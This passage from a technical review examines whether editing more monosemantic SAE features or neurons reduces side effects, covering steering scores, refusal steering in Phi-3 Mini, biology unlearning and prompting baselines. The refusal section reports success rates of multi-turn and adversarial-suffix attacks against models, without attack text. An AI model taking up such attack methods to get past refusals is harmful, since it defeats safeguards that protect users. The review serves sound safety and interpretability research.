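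| Active latents per token | Rank correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| About 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| About 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| About 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| About 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| About 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first correlation is clearly different from zero. The negative value at 520 active latents could easily be due to chance.

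Sparsity may account for part of the overall correlation. Wang and colleagues found that interpretability generally fell as more latents became active. If steering also worked less well in denser dictionaries, for whatever reason, the two scores would be correlated across the full set. Among SAEs of matched sparsity, the correlation averaged only 0.17, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.36, which includes zero.

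Even the matched-sparsity comparisons mix different language models. Each group contains 15 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs and three models, although Wang and colleagues describe each comparison as varying one factor while holding the others fixed. If one model's features are both easier to describe and easier to steer, the group will show a correlation even if interpretability makes no difference within any model. Their correlations within single models, from 0.22 to 0.46, avoid this problem but mix all six levels of sparsity. With 90 SAEs, they could control for model and sparsity together, but they report no such analysis.

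### What the steering score measures

A language model rated every steered passage from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept appears ($C$), whether the text is still related to the instruction ($I$), and whether it is fluent ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the ratings is zero:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

The concept rating measures the target effect, while the other two register certain side effects. Combining them can give very different edits the same score:

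| Result of steering | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible happens | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The concept appears faintly, with no damage | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The concept is prominent, but the text drifts off topic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The concept is prominent, but the text is unreadable | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between the second and third rows would matter a great deal to an editor worried about collateral damage. The ratings also don't capture side effects that leave a passage fluent and on topic, such as a false claim or a change in the model's attitude.

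Most edits in this experiment failed altogether. Before feature selection, the average scores were 0.133 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.142 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.171 for Qwen. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at least 82 percent of the steered passages must have scored zero. The correlation of 0.298 therefore mostly reflects how often steering worked at all, and is weak evidence of how clean the successful edits were.

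Wang and colleagues had interpretability and steering scores for each of the 9,000 latents in the study but compared only the averages for each dictionary. Comparing latents within a dictionary would have tested whether more interpretable latents steer better when the model, design and sparsity are the same. Reporting the concept, fluency and relevance ratings separately would also have made it possible to compare fluency and relevance among latents with the same concept rating.

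### Selecting features that change the output

Because so many features had no useful effect, Wang and colleagues looked for a way to find the ones that did. They amplified each latent after the neutral phrase "From my experience," and measured how much this changed the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. They kept the latents that raised or lowered it by an unusually large amount. For comparison, they also selected latents by Arad and colleagues' output score.

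| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both methods are based on what a feature does to the output, not on what activates it, and both raised the average steering score by at least 70 percent. This supports the distinction between input and output features. The figures for the new method are probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues tried several small subsets of latents for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. That raises the average even if the method of forming the subsets is useless.

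After this selection, the correlation with interpretability was −0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features and may even be harmful. But they correlated interpretability with the percentage by which selection improved each SAE's steering score, and this can give a different answer from the improved score itself:

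| SAE | Score before selection | Score after selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More interpretable | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Less interpretable | 0.10 | 0.30 | 200% |

In this invented example, the more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection but gains less from it. Interpretable SAEs tended to start with higher scores, which left less room for a large percentage gain. They could therefore still have the better features after selection even if interpretability has a near-zero correlation with gain. To support their conclusion, Wang and colleagues would need to correlate interpretability with the scores after selection.

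### Deleting a class's main latents

The highest correlations between monosemanticity and editing come from image models. Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of three networks (DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2), varying the sparsity, width and training method. For each SAE, they trained a simple classifier to recognise 100 image classes from the latents. They then deleted the latents with the largest weights for a class and measured how much accuracy on that class fell.

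Across the 18 SAEs, they correlated this drop with the latents' average monosemanticity, measured with their own Tversky score and with the embedding-based score of Pach and colleagues.

| Network | Tversky, 1 latent deleted | Tversky, 32 deleted | Embedding-based, 1 deleted | Embedding-based, 32 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
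| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Filus and Pokuciński found that deleting one latent did more damage to the chosen class in dictionaries with higher scores. This held for all three networks and both scores. With CLIP, the relationship disappeared when they deleted 32 latents. They suggest that this is partly because some of the CLIP classifiers were already inaccurate. Classifiers using the SAEs with ten active latents per image were only 56 to 72 percent accurate, so they had less accuracy to lose.

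A larger fall in accuracy on the chosen class means that a single deletion has a larger target effect, which is useful to an editor but isn't evidence of fewer side effects. The results don't include accuracy on the other 99 classes. A latent for fur might matter greatly for recognising one breed of dog, and deleting it would then lower accuracy on that breed and on other furry animals.

Sparsity could again produce much of the correlation. SAEs with ten active latents per image tended to have higher Tversky scores, and in CLIP and BLIP2 they also tended to show larger falls after one deletion. A classifier with only ten active latents depends more on each one than a classifier with 64, so deleting the most important latent would do more damage even if the latents were no purer. Each network has only six SAEs at each level of sparsity, so checking the correlation within a level would require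 training more.

The deletions also took place in the classifier's input and not inside the network. If $f_k$ is the activation of latent $k$ and $w_{ck}$ is its weight for class $c$, the classifier computes a score for each class,

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,f_k$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. Deleting latent $k$ lowers $s_c$ by $w_{ck}f_k$ and has no other effect. No later layers can spread the damage, compensate for it or react to an unusual activation, so the test removes most of the mechanisms that make real edits messy. It also makes side effects easy to calculate, because the weights show exactly how each deletion changes the score of every other class. Filus and Pokuciński could test whether more monosemantic dictionaries allow cleaner deletions by measuring accuracy on the remaining 99 classes with the classifiers they have already trained, and comparing SAEs at equal losses on the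 chosen class.

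## Side effects of editing features that look monosemantic

Several teams have tried to make a specific change to a chatbot, such as reducing its bias or removing its knowledge of biological weapons, by editing an SAE feature whose label matched the goal. They then measured what else changed. These case studies can show that editing a clearly labeled feature sometimes has side effects, but not that editing a less monosemantic unit would have done more damage, because none of the teams scored their features for monosemanticity or edited a less monosemantic unit until it had the same target effect.

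### Political stances and social biases

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, using nine strengths between −20 and 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed relatively little for any of the features. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply.

Even within the safe range, some features changed answers on topics their labels didn't cover. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points. A feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 percent and its age-bias score by 13 percent.

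The anti-abortion feature does not appear to fire on text about immigration, so ablating it should not change how the model handles such text. But steering adds the feature's decoder direction whatever the text is about. If that direction overlaps with one for views on immigration, steering will affect those views too, even though ablation would not, as with the latent for A in the earlier toy example. Another possibility is that steering leads the model to represent the speaker as conservative in later layers, which then changes its answers to the immigration questions.

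Some of the surprising results could be due to chance. The 29 features and 11 kinds of bias make 319 combinations, and the team estimated each answer from only ten samples per question. They also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how it understood the question.

Changes outside a feature's label are not always damage. Editing a feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 percent, as expected of a neutral model choosing between two options. Editing a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories of one test without reducing accuracy. These broad effects fit the broad goal of reducing bias.

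### Refusal and general ability

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. They asked it for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and found fewer than 100 SAE features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped candidates from this set to 12 on 250 test prompts and chose the feature that most consistently increased refusals of harmful prompts. The table gives results, in percent, for this feature at two strengths and for a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to consider safety before answering.

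| | Unedited | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| Accuracy on maths word problems | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

The extra refusals of harmless prompts are consistent with the feature's label, which is refusal. The editors wanted the model to refuse only harmful requests, so even a perfectly monosemantic refusal feature would have been too broad.

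The loss of general ability is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the wrong answers, and accuracy fell in every category of MMLU, including mathematics. The edited model also chose option C far more often than any other. This preference could lower a multiple-choice score without any loss of knowledge, but accuracy fell even further on the word problems, where the model writes out its answers.

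A similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B produced the same kind of trade-off. Clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60 to 80 percent but lowered MMLU accuracy from 68 to 59 percent.

### Strength and the choice of feature

Much of the damage to Phi-3 Mini came from the strength of the edit. Clamping the feature to 10 lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.3 points for each additional point of harmful prompts refused. Going from 10 to 12 lowered it by 4.2 points for each additional point. Part of that jump is a ceiling effect, because the model was already refusing 91 percent of harmful prompts. Multi-turn attacks had no such ceiling, and the accuracy loss per point still rose from 0.8 to 2.2. The feature was equally monosemantic at both strengths, so monosemanticity can't explain the difference.

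To test whether the damage was specific to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues also steered with a feature for Western philosophy. This could lower benchmark scores even more, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They conclude that the losses reflect a general limitation of feature steering rather than a conflict between safety and ability. Steering with a random direction of the same length would show how much damage any change of that size does.

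The side effects also depended on which feature was edited. O'Brien and colleagues tested a second refusal feature, apparently clamped to 12. The table compares this feature with the main one, clamped to 10, by dividing each side effect by the gain in harmful prompts refused.

| | Main feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in harmful prompts refused | 32.3 | 20.8 |
| Harmless prompts refused, per point gained | 1.07 | 0.65 |
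| MMLU accuracy lost, per point gained | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Word-problem accuracy lost, per point gained | 0.39 | 0.27 |

The second feature did less damage to word problems and harmless prompts relative to its effect, but more to MMLU. Both features mediate refusal, but neither did less damage on every measure, so a single purity score could not have predicted both results.

Clamping both features to only 4 appeared to cause much less collateral damage. It reduced the success rate of one kind of automated attack, which adds a string of characters that makes the model comply, from 54 to 13 percent. Accuracy fell by 3 points on MMLU and did not fall on word problems. However, O'Brien and colleagues had generated the strings without steering, so a modest change to the model might have been enough to stop them from working, whatever feature caused it.

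### Removing knowledge of biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to make two small Gemma models fail multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To reduce the chance of mistaking a lucky guess for knowledge, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. This left 172 of the original 1,273 questions for the older model.

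One feature in the older model fires on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, replacing its activation with a fixed value wherever it was active. When they set it to zero, which amounts to ablating the feature, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 0.99. Setting it to about −20 made the model give a wrong answer a probability above 0.99. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall at any value down to −30.

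Ablating this feature was harmless only because the ablation had no effect. The edit that worked pushed in the opposite direction by about twice the feature's highest observed activation of 10.9. Even then, the model answered correctly in 5 of the 24 orders.

Farrell and colleagues also edited randomly chosen features that were active on the same question. Some had no effect on the answer, and others changed it but caused large side effects. Only the biology features changed the answer with little other damage. This is good evidence that the choice of feature matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of monosemanticity. A feature that fires on punctuation would do widespread damage when set to −20 even if punctuation were the only thing it represented.

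Editing a single feature affects the answers to only some of the questions, so they then edited 10, 20 or 50 features at once in the newer model. They discarded features that fired too often on Wikipedia text, then chose from the rest those that fired often on hazardous biology text. They compared this method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains three layers to distort the model's activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text.

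SAE edits and RMU could remove similar amounts of knowledge. When they did, the SAE edits reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU but raised the loss on web text less. Farrell and colleagues conclude that SAE unlearning has side effects similar to or larger than those of RMU, and that either SAEs or the ways of editing them need to improve.

The two measures of side effects may disagree because one averages over tokens and the other scores whole questions. If ten features each fire on 0.2 percent of ordinary tokens, an edit changes the activations on at most 2 percent of tokens, which barely affects the average loss. But in a 100-token question, those features fire twice on average, and each time the edit pushes the activations far from their normal values, which could be enough to change the answer.

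To test whether the direction of the push mattered, Farrell and colleagues also intervened wherever the biology features were active but pushed along the directions of random features. In the newer model, this removed much less knowledge than the original edit and raised the loss more, but in the older model it worked about as well. Detecting the relevant text with the encoder seems to have been enough in the older model, and almost any large push at those tokens would spoil the answer. A feature can therefore seem to give precise control over a body of knowledge when it is only good at detecting text about it.

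### Restricting when an edit applies

One way to reduce collateral damage without finding purer features may be to steer only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as potentially harmful, as O'Brien and colleagues propose. Clamping the main refusal feature to 10 lowers the MMLU score by 10.2 points when it applies to every question. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5 percent of these harmless questions, the average drop would be about 0.5 points, though the edit would be just as damaging on the flagged questions. The reduction in side effects would come from the classifier's accuracy, so edits to a polysemantic unit would benefit in the same way.

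Later unlearning papers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in different ways. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) clamps features conditionally and argues that this makes SAEs usable for unlearning. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses a contrastive SAE for selective unlearning. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses an SAE to guide changes to the model's internal representations. If methods like these reduce side effects, the cause could be the condition, the training or the features, and identifying it would require a comparison that changes one of them at a time.

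### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting the model for the desired behaviour is a simpler alternative to steering. In the refusal experiment, the system prompt reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks to 29 percent and lowered the MMLU score by less than 1 point. Steering at the higher strength left 33 percent of attacks successful and lowered the score by 33 points. The prompt did worse on single harmful requests, where it raised refusals by only 11 points. *Mind the coherence gap*, an informal evaluation of Goodfire's automatic feature steering, also compares steering with prompting and finds that it is hard to keep steered text coherent.

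AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, made this comparison on a larger scale, covering 500 concepts. Even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. The benchmark uses the same combined score for concept, relevance and fluency as the study of ninety dictionaries, so it can't separate weak edits from damaging ones either.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured side effects much more broadly, comparing 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models with eleven measures that include mathematics, social bias, wrongful refusals and vulnerability to attack. They put all eleven on a common scale and averaged the losses. They also varied the strength of each adjustable method, so readers can see its side effects at different levels of the intended effect.

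No activation-steering method had both a larger target effect and smaller average side effects than prompting in either model. To check whether this depended on weighting all eleven measures equally, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. The result held for more than 99.8 percent of the sets in both models. When they drew weights concentrated on a few measures, it held for 89 percent of the sets in the smaller model and 92 percent in the larger.

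Some methods had larger target effects than prompting, so this doesn't mean that prompting beat every method. The table shows results for four methods in the smaller model, each at the strength with the best combined score. All ratings run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Relevance lost per point of concept gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
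| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| A-PSR (learned steering at every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| DiffMean (difference between average activations) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.84 |

Some relevance is lost because the target is a concept that may have nothing to do with the request. But every method had the same kind of target, so this can't explain why DiffMean lost seven times as much relevance as prompting for each point gained in concept score.

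This test favoured SAE features because Yang and colleagues took their 500 concepts from a list of SAE feature labels, so every concept had a feature with a matching label. For each concept, they tested that feature and the one whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. Neither version appears in the results behind the table, which exclude methods that improved the combined score by less than 0.1. Methods that don't train the intervention for its effect, including both SAE versions, tended to have worse trade-offs.

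Choosing the feature that best detects a concept still means selecting it by the inputs it responds to. Arad and colleagues found that SAE features steer much better when researchers select them for their effect on the output. Neither SAE version used that kind of selection, so these results may understate what SAE steering can do. They do show that a matching label and good detection are not enough to make a feature steer well.

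Stronger steering generally increased both the target effect and the side effects. At low strengths, however, some edits slightly improved MMLU scores, and reversing their direction removed the improvement or lowered the scores. If only the size of the edit mattered, both directions would do similar damage, so at these strengths the side effects depend on which concept is added.

### Related concepts and overlapping directions

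Anthropic also tried using prompts to change the model's answers on abortion and immigration. In limited tests, the off-target effects were comparable to those of feature steering. If an instruction about one subject shifts answers on the other, the model has probably learned that political opinions on the two are linked. Replacing the steered feature with a purer one might not remove that link.

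In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) tested whether links like this follow from the geometry of a model's activations. They built 32 directions for pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard, by subtracting the activations for one set of words from those for their opposites. They then asked Llama models to match each of 360 words to one of two opposites, while steering only that word's tokens.

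Suppose "piano" is steered towards beautiful with a push 0.33 times the length of the activation vector, the size used in every test. If the beautiful direction has a cosine of 0.4 with the soft direction, the readout for soft rises by 0.4 × 0.33, or about 0.13, times that length, and the model should become more likely to call the piano soft. This spillover tended to be larger for pairs of directions with a higher cosine. The 70-billion-parameter model had much smaller spillovers than the 3-billion-parameter model, but its intended effects were also much smaller, so steering it wasn't necessarily cleaner.

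The overlaps also matched human associations. Kozlowski and Boutyline compared them with a survey in which 1,750 people rated the same words. The directions for two scales tended to have a higher cosine similarity when people's ratings linked those scales. These overlaps seem to carry information, although overlap is only a drawback in the usual account of superposition. A model that stores "beautiful" and "soft" in similar directions can apply some of what it learns about one to the other.

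Editing a monosemantic latent can still cause side effects, because a latent that fires only on beauty and one that fires only on softness could have overlapping decoder directions.

However, the directions in this experiment were differences between averages, not SAE features, so they may be mixtures of features. The strongest pattern among them was a general contrast between good and bad. Suppose the beautiful direction is 0.8 of something specific to beauty plus 0.6 of general goodness, and the soft direction is 0.8 of something specific to softness plus 0.6 of general goodness. Their cosine is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, all of it from the shared part. If an SAE had a separate latent for goodness, an editor could steer with only the part specific to beauty and leave softness alone. Purer units would then reduce the side effect, although the edit would no longer include the sense that beauty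 is good.

### Effects between 67 behaviours

Overlap predicts side effects much less well when the behaviours are more complex. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, studied 67 behaviours of chat models, such as being concise, taking initiative and admitting uncertainty. They computed a steering direction for each behaviour from the difference between average activations on contrasting prompts. They then steered three models along these directions at five strengths that left the text intact. A language model rated every response, about 128,000 per steered model, from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

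Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model. The typical change in ratings was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. These side effects come from the particular directions rather than from steering too strongly, since the team had excluded strengths that degraded the text.

A single pattern, running from terse answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in the effects. Some of these effects follow from the edit's target, because a model can't become more concise and also explain everything in greater depth. But response length accounted for at most 19 percent of the effects.

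The cosine between two directions explained at most 23 percent of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever of the two is steered, but the side effects often differed. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a reliable effect each way, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases.

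In the first-order formula, the effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B depends on how A's direction lines up with the gradient for B. The reverse effect depends on how B's direction lines up with the gradient for A, so the two effects can differ. In Kozlowski and Boutyline's test, the model chose between two words much like those used to build the direction, so the direction and the gradient were probably more closely aligned than they are for a behaviour spread over a whole response.

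Ong and colleagues tried to forecast side effects by estimating, from unsteered text alone, how a steering edit changes as it passes through the model's layers. For the largest predicted effects, their forecasts of whether a behaviour would increase or decrease were right 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* also tries to predict the side effects of steering SAE features.

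The size of an effect depended mainly on the behaviour measured. Some behaviours changed easily regardless of steering direction, and ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity identified the largest side effects better than the forecasting method did. If SAE features follow the same pattern, choosing a purer feature would do little to reduce side effects on the most sensitive behaviours.

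## Training networks to have more monosemantic units

The experiments so far compared units that differ in monosemanticity but also in other properties, such as strength, depth and how often they fire. A researcher can avoid some of these differences by training two networks on the same data, pushing one towards monosemantic units, and running a matched comparison of edits in the two. This could be the strongest test of the five claims, because it changes monosemanticity directly instead of comparing units that already vary in it.

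None of the studies below completes this experiment. Most changed the training and then measured only how well the network performed. The clearest measurements of side effects come from SAEs trained with labels and from a network built from many small parts.

### Equal performance from different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks on artificial data with 512 known features. An average input contained 8 of them, compressed into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the strength of all 512. It had one layer of neurons, usually 1,024. To score neuron $i$, they switched on one feature at a time and compared its strongest response with the sum of its responses:

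$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\sum_j h_i(F_j)}$$

Here $h_i(F_j)$ is the neuron's activation when only feature $j$ is present. A neuron that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

On this task, changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changed how monosemantic the neurons were without affecting the final loss. At the highest rate in one set of runs, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, 5 had two, and the other 4 had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

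The monosemantic neurons had negative offsets, which filter out interference as in the earlier toy example. Jermyn and colleagues used such offsets to produce monosemantic neurons deliberately. They started every offset near −1, so that no neuron in the layer fired, and let the offsets shrink toward zero until neurons began to fire and learn. Networks trained this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tested.

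With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks, which started with negative offsets, performed slightly worse than ordinary ones, but with more than 512 they performed slightly better. Giving every feature its own neuron takes at least as many neurons as features, and the extra neurons need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computation by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss so much that smaller, fully connected layers did better with the same computation. Monosemantic neurons also became rare when many features were present at once, and almost none remained when an average input contained about 128 features.

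They did not edit the finished networks, so they did not measure side effects, but their analysis suggests what some edits would do. Even the most monosemantic networks kept about 65 polysemantic neurons, which together raised every feature's output slightly. For most features, this shared contribution was between 0.09 and 0.16 when the feature was at full strength. Ablating a feature's own neuron would leave that much of its output in place, and removing that remainder would mean editing neurons that serve nearly all the other features.

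### Training for and against class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained image classifiers with the class selectivity index built into the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{\text{SI}}$$

$\overline{\text{SI}}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A positive α rewards units for responding mainly to one class, and a negative α penalises them for it. The table shows results for an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

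| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | no clear difference from ordinary training |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| 5 | not given | about 25% |

Moderately reducing selectivity improved accuracy by 2 points, while even the smallest reward for selectivity lowered accuracy. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

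A network could reduce the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the directions with the highest selectivity. These directions were more selective than the units, but they too became less selective as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether rewarding selectivity had lowered accuracy by making some units permanently inactive. Replacing ReLU with an activation function designed to prevent this kept the units active but barely improved accuracy.

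These results concern selectivity for classes, which is a poor measure of monosemanticity, as with the snow units in VGG-16. Accuracy may have fallen because training forced units to give up features that several classes share. Jermyn and colleagues scored neurons against the true features and found no such drop when neurons were plentiful.

Leavitt and Morcos removed no units from these networks. They wanted to know whether networks need selective units, and they argued that ablation can't show this because it removes a unit from a network that has learned to rely on it. An editor also changes a network that has learned to rely on its units, so ablation is relevant to side effects. The networks trained with α at 0 and −3 would be useful to compare because they have similar accuracy but a threefold difference in selectivity. An experimenter could remove units from each until accuracy on one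 class had fallen by the same amount, then compare the accuracy lost on the other 199 classes.

### Latents tied to labels

Guided SAEs change the dictionary without changing the network. In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) observed that an ordinary SAE may have no single latent for a concept an editor cares about. In their example, the best latent of an existing SAE for Llama 3 8B detected a concept with 75 percent accuracy. Without that latent, the next best still reached about 70 percent, so the information was spread over several latents.

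Their method reserves one latent for each labelled concept. Every latent takes a value between 0 and 1. In addition to the usual reconstruction loss, training uses a second objective that pushes each reserved latent to match its label. A latent reserved for toxicity should be near 1 on toxic text and near 0 elsewhere. They steer with the latent's decoder direction, scaled to the size of the activations, so the edit adds no reconstruction error.

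Härle and colleagues tested guided SAEs on toxicity, writing style and private personal attributes. They report that these SAEs scored much higher on their Feature Monosemanticity Score than ordinary ones, and that steering with them was more effective and reduced text quality less. This supports the idea that editing more monosemantic features causes fewer side effects, but text quality covers only some of those effects. Steering away from toxicity could also change the model's opinions or make it refuse more often while its text remained fluent.

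The labels could explain the improvement equally well. They specify which concept the editor will want to change, and the directions that DAS learned from labels also edited far more cleanly than SAE features. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by using the same labels to train some latents on one concept and others on two unrelated concepts. If monosemanticity matters, the latents trained on one concept should steer more cleanly.

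A latent that matches its labels can still have a decoder direction that mixes in other features. The label objective affects when the latent fires, while the reconstruction loss shapes the direction it adds to the reconstruction. If toxic text in the training data also tends to be informal, including informality in the toxicity direction can reduce the reconstruction error. Steering with that direction would then also change the text's style, even if the latent detected toxicity perfectly.

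### Many small experts and few connections

Monet, a language model that Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, has specialised units built into its architecture. It is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small subnetworks and a router that selects which of them to use for each token. Monet has 262,144 experts per layer, whereas most such models have at most a few hundred. It forms them by combining parts from two pools of 512, so the number of parameters grows much more slowly than the number of experts.

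Park and colleagues tested for side effects. For each of 14 subject areas, they removed the experts that the router used mainly for that subject, then measured accuracy on all 14. They reported that the losses fell mainly on the chosen subject. They ran similar tests on SAE features in Gemma 2, on the experts of a conventional mixture-of-experts model and on the neurons of an ordinary language model, and found that the losses were less concentrated on the chosen subject. They also removed experts for programming languages and for toxic text, and reported little loss of general ability.

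This experiment comes close to testing the claim about training, although the models it compared differed in training and ability as well as in their units. The way Park and colleagues chose the experts also explains some of the separation. Removing an expert that the router seldom uses outside physics can't do much damage elsewhere, as with the French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues ablated. Such an expert needn't be monosemantic. If it stored ten unrelated facts about physics, it would be just as safe to remove when the aim was to remove physics, but not when the aim was to remove only one of those facts.

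In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained small language models with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This limits how many later computations can use a neuron's output, a number that most monosemanticity scores don't measure. Editing a neuron that feeds three others can cause damage in fewer ways than editing one that feeds thousands.

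Researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, when they fixed everything else at its average value. These parts were smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. When the researchers ablated only such a part, the model failed at the task. Both tests measured performance only on the task itself. To measure side effects, an experimenter would ablate the part for quotation marks and check whether the model could still match brackets and predict ordinary text.

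Sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable. Increasing model size improved this trade-off, but it remained difficult to scale the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

### The dispute over ability

If monosemantic units make networks less capable, developers will be reluctant to train for them, even if editing them causes less collateral damage. Two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether they do. *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2024) argues that large models do well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons, and that training should suppress such neurons.

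Their evidence about model size comes from neurons for French in three Pythia models. Deactivating one of these neurons substantially raised the loss only on French text, and the increase was smaller in larger models. The test checked for side effects on other languages, but it used ordinary networks and did not compare these neurons with polysemantic ones. The smaller effect in larger models could simply mean that more neurons are involved in processing French. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025), which continues this line of research, describes the link between scale and lower monosemanticity as "only tentatively validated".

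To find neurons to suppress, Wang and colleagues use a score that needs no labels. It compares a neuron's current activation $z$ with its average $\bar z$ and variance $S^2$ on earlier inputs:

$$\phi = \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

The score φ measures how unusual an activation is. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on a fraction $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest. When it fires, φ is $(1-p)/p$, which is 99 for a neuron that fires on 1 percent of inputs and 1 for a neuron that fires on half of them. A neuron that fires on French and on HTTP requests, each half a percent of the data, also scores 99. The score therefore detects rare activity, whether or not the neuron responds to a single feature.

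Their method replaces the highest-scoring activation with the neuron's average, so later layers learn not to depend on it. It also reverses the training signal to earlier layers, which pushes the activation towards its average in future. They compared this method with two simpler replacements that, by their own analysis, don't reduce monosemanticity. The table shows the largest image model's change in φ after a training update and its accuracy on ImageNet, along with the language model BERT's average score on the GLUE language tests.

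| Method | Change in φ | ImageNet accuracy | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.003% | 85.1% | 79.6 |
| Fixed average | +0.017% | 84.6% | 79.6 |
| Average, signal kept | +0.044% | 85.1% | 79.8 |
| Average, signal reversed | −0.013% | 85.1% | 80.2 |

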